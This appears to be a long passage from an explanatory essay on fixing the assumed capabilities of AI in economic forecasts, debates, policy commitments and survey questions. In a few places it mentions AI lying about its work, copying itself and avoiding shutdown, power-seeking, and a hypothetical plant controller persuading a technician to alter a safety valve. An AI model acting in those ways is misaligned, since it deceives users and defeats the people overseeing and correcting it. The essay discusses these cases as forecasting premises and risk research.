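| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 15.4% | about 7.9% |

Before conversion, 15.4% looks almost five times as high as the economists' 3.3%, but on the same basis it is less than two and a half times as high. The economists' forecast for the rapid scenario falls between the modest and substantial scenarios, and the AI experts' forecast of 3.7% matches the substantial one.

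The extreme scenario leaves out the advances in robotics that the survey's rapid scenario includes, but it produces more growth because Korinek and colleagues assume much more diffusion. In their model, AI does 90% of its work without a person and creates no new tasks for people. Unemployment reaches 11.9% overall, about twice what the economists expected in the rapid scenario, and 17.9% among office and professional workers.

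The effect of diffusion is easy to see in the arithmetic. AI's contribution to productivity in the model depends on three numbers multiplied together: the share of tasks it can do, how often people use it, and the productivity gain. The gain enters as a logarithm, so AI that makes work 2.2 times as productive counts as 0.8. For the extreme scenario, this gives:

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24

If people used the same AI only as often as in the modest scenario, the result would be:

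0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08

That is a third as large, and much closer to the substantial scenario's 0.054. So an economist could accept all of the extreme scenario's assumptions about AI's abilities and still reject 15% growth if she had a reason to expect slow diffusion.

In the extreme scenario, nearly all the growth comes from AI doing ordinary jobs. AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because research still depends on physical work. Many people who expect explosive growth instead think it will come from AI doing research, and the economists in the survey also thought research offered the most potential. Korinek and colleagues think the true effect on research could be larger, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

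The research group Epoch AI makes very different assumptions in its model GATE. According to Cunningham's summary, GATE predicts that the world economy will be growing by 30% a year by 2035 under its default settings. GATE calculates how much AI can automate from how much computing power the world buys. An imaginary planner chooses that amount to make households as well off as possible. The planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together made capital investments of about $450 billion that year, less than a fiftieth as much.

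GATE lets the whole economy reorganize around AI as soon as that is profitable, which is nearly the opposite of what people assume when they imagine AGI in an otherwise unchanged world. This helps show what the technology might allow, but it makes GATE a poor forecast of what investors and governments will do. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he doesn't expect growth in the United States to average 30% a year over the next ten years.

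Korinek and colleagues also used their model to estimate what the public's views about AI would imply for GDP. In August 2026 they surveyed 10,980 US adults, asking what AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save, among other things. Opinions varied widely. For example, 39% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40% said it never would be. The researchers then ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6% higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI, which corresponds to average growth of about 3.7% a year from 2025 to 2029.

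When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, the median answer was 2.4%. The gap may arise because the two surveys reached different people at different times, or because the model exaggerates AI's effects. But we would also expect a gap if people find it easier to predict AI's capabilities than to work out their economic effects.

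## How can a debate keep its capability premise fixed?

Karger and colleagues could give every respondent the same description of an AI, but people in a debate have to write the description themselves. Two opposing teams managed to do this in 2025. One had written the scenario *AI 2027*, and the other *AI as Normal Technology*.

In July of that year, members of both teams attended a workshop at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for a strong disagreement about the next few years and were surprised not to find one. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which the others revised until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

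### Before and after "strong AGI"

The teams began by defining "strong AGI", because different meanings of the term had caused "substantial confusion". They use it to mean something like "humans in the cloud". Such systems would learn, adapt, act on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and could do virtually everything people can do, but faster and cheaper.

Both teams agree that AI will be a normal technology until then. They expect that when AI takes over a task, the people who did it will probably be able to switch to another. Automating part of AI research will speed up the research as a whole only modestly, because some other part will hold it back. Industries will hand over tasks slowly, as they come to trust AI with them. The teams also think AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be very surprised if it still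 couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

They also agree that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade, "things would not be normal at all". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, concede this only for an early arrival, and consider a gradual one too far off to foresee. They expect strong AGI to require a lot of feedback from the real world, which would slow its development. If it came within ten years anyway, they would conclude that their view had failed or was no longer useful. They are treating its arrival as evidence about what kind of world we live in, as a forecaster does with "if it is built".

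This agreement follows partly from the definition of strong AGI. An economy absorbs ordinary machines because workers move to tasks that the machines can't do. Strong AGI is defined as better than people at moving to new tasks, so anyone who accepts the definition has already ruled out that adjustment. The word "deploys" also assumes some diffusion. The agreement is still useful, because someone who expects the next decade to be normal now knows which assumption to reject.

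The teams still disagree about a good deal:

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | The *AI 2027* team |
|---|---|---|
| Could strong AGI come out of a lab? | No, it needs feedback from real use | Yes, especially once AI automates AI research |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Little about whether AI can do the job | More, at least for some tests of AI research |
| When will AI stop making simple mistakes? | Probably much later than the other team expects | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten |
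| Can people control AI without solving alignment? | Other kinds of control will help | Only while AI is fairly weak |

The statement is least clear about systems between today's and strong AGI. It counts all of them as "before" strong AGI, and the teams agreed that such AI won't be able to work on its own for long periods. A year later METR estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is long. The *AI 2027* team had anticipated this problem in a footnote, which says that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI, particularly if it takes a long time to get from matching top humans at many jobs to matching them at nearly all.

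The teams found it easier to agree on policy. They want governments to watch for companies secretly making rapid gains in AI, and they don't want current AI to have autonomous control of critical systems. Several members of the *AI 2027* team have since gone much further. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, they recommend making all AI research public and delaying superintelligence until 2040.

### Choosing a description

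Most speakers borrow a definition or don't give one. Hanna and Bender (2025) complain in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI tend to suit the financial interests of whoever is trying to build it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes an illusion of consensus, in which people use the term as if they agreed on its meaning and so never discuss what they want from AI research.

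Small differences in wording can change which systems count as AGI. OpenAI's charter, which Hanna and Bender quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A 2025 report by the policy research organization RAND and the Centre for Future Generations counts systems that "match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work". An AI that equaled people at office work but needed supervision and couldn't lay bricks might meet RAND's definition but not OpenAI's.

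Some writers list properties instead. In a 2022 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set three conditions for the systems that worried him. The systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. They make and carry out plans to reach objectives. They also understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people. He left whether they would actually seek power out of the definition and argued for an answer separately.

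Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a longer list in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Its owners can run millions of copies.

Other researchers prefer a scale. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI that compare a system with skilled adults across most cognitive tasks. A "competent" system matches at least the median, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores systems out of 100 across ten areas of cognition, with a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 a little under 60.

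Scott Alexander uses a share of jobs in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, where AGI is AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. These descriptions settle different things:

| Description | How able is it? | Does it work alone? | What about speed and cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's conditions | Beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power | It plans, but for how long is open | Open |
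| Amodei's list | Beats Nobel winners in most relevant fields | For days or weeks | Very fast, cost open |
| Strong AGI in the joint statement | Matches top humans at virtually everything | Yes | Faster and cheaper than people |
| Levels of AGI | A percentile of skilled adults | A separate scale covers this | Open |
| *A Definition of AGI* | A score against an educated adult | Open | Speed is one of the ten areas, cost open |
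| Alexander's share of jobs | Enough for 90% of knowledge work | As much as the jobs require | Open |
| METR's task length | Succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length | Yes, on the tasks tested | Open |

The right definition of AI depends on the argument. A debate about wages needs one that includes cost, which Carlsmith's conditions leave out. In a debate about whether people could lose control of AI, cost matters less than whether the AI can plan. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists forum (2026) thought benchmarks were a poor way to define AI when judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system can automate much of research and development or operate on its own for a long time.

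Alexander also shows how to move between levels of capability openly, by defining each one so that readers can dispute his forecasts without wondering which AI he means. He defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that *does* half of them, and gives it an even chance of being shorter than ten years. He also defines the time from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and gives that an even chance of being under four years. So he expects AI to surpass the geniuses before ordinary AGI has finished spreading.

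### Strong in some skills and weak in others

Real systems have very uneven skills, which is a problem for all these descriptions. Alexander calls the skills "spiky" and expects that even AIs that beat human experts may be "massively superhuman in some ways but idiots in others".

A single score can hide which abilities a system lacks. Suppose one system gets 90% in each of Hendrycks's ten areas, and another gets full marks in nine but zero in storing long-term memories. Both score 90% overall, but the second, though highly capable in other ways, would not remember a client the next day. This is a realistic worry because GPT-5 scored zero in that area. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the total can mislead.

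A share of tasks can mislead in a similar way. Imagine an AI that can do 95% of all office tasks, and suppose that each job consists of 20 tasks chosen at random. The chance that the AI can do every task in a given job is:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

Suppose an AI could do 95% of tasks, and each job were a random collection of 20 tasks. It could then do only about 36% of jobs without help. Real jobs aren't random collections, but two speakers who both say "95%" could still be imagining very different labor markets.

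Average performance is also a poor guide to the worst mistakes. According to Asterisk, both teams think AI may do well at a task on average and still fail far worse than any person would. A human travel agent might book an inconvenient flight to Paris but won't book one to London and then lie about it. Such failures probably don't matter in a debate about writing advertisements, but a debate about running a power station needs a capability premise that includes how often the AI fails badly as well as how good it usually is.

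### When both sides accept the premise and still disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute tested how far long, careful argument can reduce disagreement about AI risk. AI specialists and generalist forecasters had disagreed widely about that risk in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. For a follow-up in April and May 2023, the institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worriers, all specialists. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, published in 2024, that the participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worrier 31.

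| Median forecast | Skeptics | Worriers |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| "Powerful AI" exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Not all of the small movement in forecasts was due to argument, since many participants gave other reasons for changing theirs. Some of the worried participants came through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, so the group may not be typical of specialists.

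The third row is the most interesting for anyone who hopes that definitions will end the dispute. The project defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and both groups thought it very likely. If we assume that only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, we can estimate how dangerous each group thought it would be:

Skeptics: 0.12% / 0.90 ≈ 0.13%

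Worriers: 20% / 0.88 ≈ 23%

This adjustment is rough, because it treats group medians as if they were one person's beliefs and ignores when in the century the AI arrives. But the worriers' figure is still about 170 times the skeptics', almost the same ratio as before, so almost none of the gap comes from doubt about whether powerful AI will exist.

The definition may cause part of the trouble because it sets a minimum capability but no maximum. An AI slightly better than people at most cognitive work meets it, and so does a superintelligence. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups disagreed about how long AI would take to get far beyond humans, so they may have imagined different systems in 2100. But a better definition wouldn't settle their other disagreements, which were about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society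 would respond.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was a report from METR or a similar group that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Yet they expected that learning whether this happened would close only about 5% of the gap. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds.

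A participant can learn something without changing sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports whether scholars who had worked with their opponents thought anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One respondent said the collaboration had shown when a colleague's intuition held and when their own did.

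### Agreeing on what to do

If beliefs change this slowly, people may do better to look for policies they can support for different reasons. Predd, Baker and colleagues take roughly this approach in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a RAND paper from March 2026. They regard the debates as polarized and want to channel them into developing concrete strategies. They think humanity needs two things to benefit from AI, and that each depends on the other. People must be able to live alongside AI while keeping a meaningful say in their own future, and rival powers need security arrangements stable enough for them to build that kind of coexistence.

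Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese version of the paper for Fudan University, highlights its claim that neither the United States nor China wants a future in which it can no longer decide its own course. That is a plausible basis for talks, but the two governments would need a capability premise before they could agree on much. Keeping that ability might require a few new laws if AI stays near its present level, or inspections of every large data center if AI becomes superintelligent. According to RAND's *Framing the Challenge*, the center behind RAND's AGI research hopes to move "beyond definitional disagreements", but it can't avoid them entirely.

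If-then commitments are a more precise way to agree. Holden Karnofsky described the general form in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment: if an AI model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer won't release it without safeguards that reliably stop it from doing so.

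This conditional is a promise rather than a prediction. Nobody has to work out what the world would be like if the condition were met, because the developer only has to check whether it has been met and act if it has. Someone who expects the capability next year can sign the same commitment as a skeptic who thinks no model will ever have it, and the skeptic gives up little by signing. The discovery of AI that copies itself and avoids shutdown, which interested both of the institute's groups, would be a reasonable condition.

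It can be hard to check whether the condition in an if-then commitment has been met. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stricter protections that its policy reserved for models able to help seriously with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It hadn't established that the model had reached that threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. That was cautious, but a company under more pressure could conclude from the same results that the threshold hadn't been reached. Testers may also miss an ability that a clever user later finds, and a company that wrote its own commitment can usually rewrite it.

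Lawmakers sometimes replace the capability with something easier to measure. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Officials can check the amount of computing more easily than they can check whether a model can help make a weapon. But as training methods become more efficient, models below the limit can do what only models above it could do before, so the law's capability premise changes even though its text doesn't.

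### A short procedure

Speakers who want to stay with one supposition can write down four things before they argue:

1. **Name the system.** Give it a label other than "AI", and a date. Burley's rule in the medieval game, that all answers are for the same instant, serves the same purpose.
2. **List its abilities.** Include what it can't do, how long it works alone, what it costs and how badly it sometimes fails.
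3. **List the facts held fixed, with a reason for each.** Amodei's essay is a good model. He lists things that would still limit a very intelligent AI, including the speed of the outside world, a lack of data and the laws of physics, and notes that AI may find ways around some of them in time.
4. **Mark each change of level.** Anyone may switch to a stronger or weaker system, but has to say so and can't use it to answer a question about the old one.

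Suppose a city is debating whether to let AI run its water treatment plant. A council member says that an AI better than any engineer would make the water safer. The plant's engineer replies that AI can't even book a flight. She answers that a superintelligence wouldn't make silly mistakes, and he says that a superintelligence might poison everyone. They have discussed three different systems (an AI better than any engineer, today's AI, and a superintelligence) without answering each other.

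Under the procedure, they would first name the system "the controller", a program the city could buy in 2030. They would then agree that it finds faults and adjusts chemicals better than the city's best engineer, runs for a month without help and costs less than an engineer's salary. They would also agree that it makes a mistake every few years that no engineer would make, has no connection to anything outside the plant and can't form plans of its own.

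The council member then proposes three facts to hold fixed. Chlorine needs time to kill germs, which is a matter of chemistry. A mechanical valve limits how much chlorine can enter the water, and the controller can't alter the valve. The staff can take over by hand, because they run the plant by hand today.

The engineer accepts the first two but not the third. If the controller ran the plant well for five years, the staff would get out of practice, and the city might stop replacing those who left. Their skill therefore depends on how good the controller is, so the council member can't assume it would stay as it is today. She suggests monthly drills. They now disagree about whether drills would keep the staff ready, and they could look at how well airline pilots keep up their skills when the autopilot does most of the flying.

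The engineer can still raise the danger of poisoning, but he has to say, "Now suppose a stronger system that makes its own plans and can persuade a technician to change the valve." The council member may reply that she wouldn't buy that system. He could then ask whether the city would notice if an update turned the controller into something like it, which is a better question than his first.

### Where the procedure fails

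A list of assumed abilities can already include the conclusion a speaker wants to prove. One description that participants in the Federation of American Scientists forum favored was AI that can "meaningfully shape military or strategic outcomes". Someone who starts from that description can't then claim to have discovered that such AI matters strategically. A skeptic makes the same mistake by defining AI as a tool and then concluding that it will do what its users want. Speakers can catch this by dropping the label and checking whether any item on the list states what they are trying to prove. The joint statement partly fails this check, since it says what strong AGI must be like "by definition".

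A list can also describe a system that nobody could build. The controller is a superb engineer that makes no plans of its own, which is believable for a water plant, but someone might also write "invents new branches of physics but makes no plans of its own". People who think that genius engineers are bound to be capable schemers would say that no system could have both properties, and listing both doesn't show that one could. More detailed lists are more likely to have this problem, and also more likely to describe a system that never arrives. *What if we just didn't build AGI* defines AGI partly as AI that acts on its own for more than a month and runs at least five times as fast as a person. An argument that relied on both figures might not apply to a slower system that was just as dangerous.

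The third step requires judgment that the procedure doesn't provide. The engineer knew the plant, so he noticed that the staff's skill depended on the controller. Nobody knows a world with superintelligence that well, and two people could honestly list different facts as fixed, though they would at least know which fact they were arguing about.

Finally, some people don't want to accept the supposition at all. Hanna and Bender think that "AGI" refers to no particular imminent technology and helps executives avoid accountability, so they have little reason to list its abilities. RAND's researchers accept AI that equals or exceeds human capabilities as "a technically credible possibility", and argue in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that assuming otherwise could leave the country with no ideas when it arrived. The two groups disagree about whether the question is worth asking, and they should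 argue about that before trying to list AGI's abilities.

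## How should a survey ask about AI that does not exist yet?

A survey question about future AI has to state what the AI is assumed to be able to do, because respondents, unlike people in a debate, can't ask which system is meant. Published polls often leave this out.

In the spring of 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US citizens whether advances in AI "will increase or decrease the total number of jobs available" in the country. Of these, 64% expected a decrease, 7% an increase and 11% no effect, and the rest weren't sure. The question didn't specify a date or what the AI could do. Two people with the same expectations about AI and jobs might therefore give different answers, because one took the question to be about the next few years, when companies will use somewhat better chatbots and agents, and the other took it to be about AI that does nearly all work, whenever that arrives.

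Respondents to the same poll seem to have had different systems in mind. While 10% said AI was already more intelligent than people, 14% said it was not at all likely ever to be. Many seem to have pictured something close to present AI even when YouGov asked about the future. 12% said AI was already better than professionals at running a business, and only 14% said it would be in ten years. For translation, the figures were 47% now and 45% in ten years. So people who expected AI to reduce jobs weren't necessarily expecting it to become much more capable.

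Adding a date to the question helps only a little. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 18% of US adults expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be positive and 39% expected it to be negative, but we don't know which AI they were judging.

### The jobs question, rewritten

A pollster could ask this instead:

> Suppose that by the end of 2035 companies can buy a computer system called System J. It does any job that people do entirely on a computer, as well as an experienced employee. It works for a month at a time without anyone checking its work, and makes serious mistakes about as often as an experienced employee. It costs half as much as an employee. It is no better at controlling robots than the systems of 2026. Some companies may choose not to use it, and laws may restrict it. Use your own judgment about how likely these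 limits are and how much they would matter. In 2040, would the United States have more jobs than in 2026, fewer, or about the same number?

The description covers office work and robots separately because a phrase like "more intelligent than people" lets each respondent decide which abilities to include. A respondent who includes capable robots will probably predict bigger job losses than one who doesn't.

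Cost and reliability have their own lines because high cost or poor reliability can offset an ability. A system that matches an accountant but costs ten times as much won't replace many accountants, and one that fails unpredictably needs an accountant to check it. As in the economists' survey, respondents judge adoption for themselves. The name "System J" avoids the terms "AI" and "computer program", whose associations affect how controllable people think a system is.

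Before this question about jobs, the pollster should ask how likely such a system is. Otherwise people who think it impossible can express that only through their answer. YouGov asked about likelihood first in its polling on AI consciousness, and 40% said that some AI systems were already conscious or would definitely or probably become so. It then asked everyone, including the doubters, whether conscious AI should have legal rights or protections, and 55% said no.

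### What respondents add to a description

Researchers call a short description of an imaginary situation a vignette. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) studied what readers assume beyond what a vignette tells them. They told 3,080 Americans about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons, and asked whether they would support attacking it. They told a random half that the country was a democracy and the rest that it wasn't.

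The researchers also asked about ten things the basic vignette didn't mention, such as the country's religion, wealth and trade with the United States. The two groups gave different answers on all ten. People who read about a democracy were more likely to picture a rich, mostly Christian country allied with the United States. If they were less willing to attack it, the imagined alliance might have been the reason.

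These respondents treated the description as new information and inferred what else was probably true, which is the "if it is built" kind of supposing. The researchers wanted the "if it were built" kind, in which only the form of government changes. A survey about AI can easily have the same problem. Someone who reads that System J exists may infer that the government never regulated AI, and then predict job losses partly because she imagines a government that doesn't protect workers.

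Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Telling people that the situation was general, and not about a specific country, did almost nothing.
- Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences on those subjects and closely related ones, but not on religion, race or wealth.
- Making the form of government depend on chance worked best. In this version an officer shot at an elected president, who either died, after which the army took over, or survived.

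The last remedy is hard to use for AI. A vignette could say that a fire destroyed the only prototype of a capable robot, or narrowly missed it, but readers would expect a rival to build another. Longer descriptions are also harder to believe, and an added detail can rule out one of the effects the question is about, as it would if the pollster said that unemployment was still low in 2040.

The most useful lesson for AI surveys is to ask what respondents assume about the world in which the system was built. A pollster could describe a more capable system to half the respondents and a less capable one to the rest, then ask everyone whether the laws on AI were strict or lax *before* the system went on sale. The system can't have changed earlier laws, so if the two groups answer differently, they are using its ability as a clue about the world that produced it.

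Answers to hypothetical questions can match real behavior closely. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, tested several designs for asking about imaginary immigrants. The best design showed two immigrants side by side, and its estimates were on average within 2 percentage points of the effects seen in real behavior. But people know a good deal about immigrants, and there is no real behavior toward a superintelligence to compare with survey answers.

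### Four questions and four invented people

After describing System J, a researcher could ask:

1. How likely is it that companies will be able to buy a system like this by the end of 2035?
2. Suppose they can. For every 100 jobs in the United States in 2026, how many would there be in 2040?
3. When you answered question 2, who did you picture checking System J's work: nobody, or a person every day?
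4. In the world you pictured, how many of the companies that could use System J were using it: a few, about half, or most?

The third question tests whether respondents understood the description and kept to it. The fourth asks about a present fact that they may have kept, namely that companies are slow to adopt new technology. A longer survey could also ask about laws, or about customers who insist on dealing with a person. Here are four invented sets of answers:

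| | Rosa | Tom | Walt | Priya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chance of such a system | 5% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2. Jobs per 100 today, if it exists | 70 | 98 | 98 | 70 |
| 3. Who checks its work | Nobody | A person, daily | Nobody | Nobody |
| 4. Companies using it | Most | Most | A few | Most |

Rosa and Priya agree about what System J would do, but Rosa doesn't expect it to exist, so she is rejecting the capability premise. Tom has made a premise shift. He pictured a system that needs daily checking, as today's often do, so his 98 doesn't answer the question. Walt kept to the description and disagrees with Priya about the effects. Their fourth answers suggest a reason, since he expects few companies to use the system and she expects most to.

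The original poll question would have hidden all this. Suppose each of them expects the number of jobs to stay at 100 if nobody builds such a system. Their overall expectations are then:

Rosa: 0.05 × 70 + 0.95 × 100 = 98.5

Tom and Walt: 0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 100 = 98.8

Priya: 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 100 = 82

Rosa, Tom and Walt would probably all have told YouGov that AI will have little or no effect on jobs, for three different reasons.

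Tom may have misread the description. The researcher can show it to him again and repeat the second question. If he now says 70, the misreading or premise shift explained his first answer. If he still says 98 and imagines that nobody checks the work, he disagrees with Priya.

Some people will answer "nobody" only because they read it in the description, like the students who stopped arguing that Julie and Mark had come to harm but never believed they were unharmed. The researcher can detect this by changing one ability at a time. For example, a random half of respondents could read that a person must check System J's work every day, with the rest of the description unchanged. If both groups predict the same number of jobs on average, either they think supervision doesn't matter or many of them ignored that line. If several abilities change at once, as in the three scenarios in the economists'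 survey, the researcher can't tell which one people responded to.

The researcher can also show a chart of past employment to a random half of each group. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) reviews many experiments that vary what respondents know in this way. A chart can improve forecasts by showing people what is normal, so a difference between those who saw it and those who didn't doesn't prove that it misled anyone. But if the chart moves forecasts toward the historical trend as much for System J as for slightly better chatbots, respondents are probably relying on it too much.

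### Forecasts that nobody can score

If nobody builds System J, nobody will find out whether Priya was right about it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a conditional forecast "observationally correct" if it is right about every condition that could still occur after the forecast, and "counterfactually correct" if it is right about the conditions that couldn't. Only observational correctness can be tested.

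Paying forecasters for accuracy can encourage dishonesty if the forecast influences which condition comes about. Suppose a hospital will buy System J only if a forecaster says that buying it makes overspending less likely. She thinks the hospital has a 50% chance of overspending if it buys the system and is certain to overspend if it doesn't. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, penalizes her by the square of the gap between her forecast and what happens, counting overspending as 1 and staying within budget as 0. If she is honest, the hospital buys the system and her penalty is 0.5² = 0.25 whether or not it overspends. If she instead says 100% for buying and 99% for not buying, the hospital doesn't buy, it overspends, and her penalty is 0.01² = 0.0001. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules can't guarantee honest forecasts in general when forecasts affect outcomes. This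 matters mainly for panels that advise governments, and little for members of the public answering a poll.

Pairs of conditional forecasts can also mislead people about cause and effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who thinks that requiring masks saves lives, but who may still predict more Covid deaths if the government requires them, because governments are more likely to do so when many people are dying. To avoid this, the paper has forecasters suppose that the policy starts immediately and that everything else stays the same at first. A survey could similarly have respondents suppose that System J goes on sale tomorrow. This leaves out the events that would lead to such a system, but also makes the supposition harder to believe.

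The same paper tests a way to reward careful forecasts that nobody can check. Forecasters win prizes for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. In an experiment with 1,284 people, one group could win money for accuracy, a second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the lottery group.

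However, those questions were about things like the weather and oil prices less than a month ahead, on which superforecasters were likely to be close to the truth. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using the method for long-range scenarios too. If the question is about superintelligence, a forecaster who expects the other panel to picture today's chatbots would win by picturing them too, so the prize could reward a premise shift.

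Researchers can at least check whether someone's forecasts are consistent. If Rosa thinks System J has a 5% chance of existing, and that job losses would be 80% likely if it did, she should give a 4% chance to both happening. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tested AI forecasters this way. Those that were more consistent on conditional probabilities were also more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9, though results on some other checks were only weakly related to accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) introduced a method that made AI forecasters both more consistent and more accurate. The questions in these tests had known answers. Consistency is weaker evidence that forecasts about System J are accurate, because Tom could picture the wrong system and still be consistent.

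### What it costs, and what a short poll can keep

All this makes a questionnaire long and tiring. The researchers left 140 of the 401 members of the public out of the growth forecasts they reported from the economists' survey, because these people's overall forecasts fell outside the range of their own forecasts for the three scenarios. A blogger complained in *Groupthink* that some questions asked ordinary people to guess what the median member of an expert panel would think. Dropping confused respondents can also bias the results, since the people who remain may be better at statistics than the public and have different views about AI.

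A description can also suggest the answer. A respondent who reads that System J can do any office job at half the cost of a human worker may guess that the pollster expects her to predict job losses. Stating what the system can't do helps a little, and so does giving some respondents a description of a weaker system written in the same style.

A short public poll can drop the chart, the background questions and the prizes. It should keep the date, a brief description and the question about likelihood:

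> Suppose that by the end of 2035 companies can buy a computer system that does any office job as well as an experienced employee, without supervision and for half the cost.
>
> 1. How likely is this?
> 2. If it happens, will the United States have more jobs in 2040 than it does now, fewer, or about the same number?

If there is room for a third question, it should ask who respondents pictured checking the system's work. The pollster could also tell a random half of respondents that the system does only half the tasks in a typical office job. YouGov's poll had a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points. If a sample of that size were split into two equal groups, the margin for the difference between them would be about 7.6 points, so the poll could detect only a fairly large effect of capability. A pollster with several systems to describe could show each person only one, much as YouGov kept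 its list of 22 abilities manageable by showing each person a random 15.
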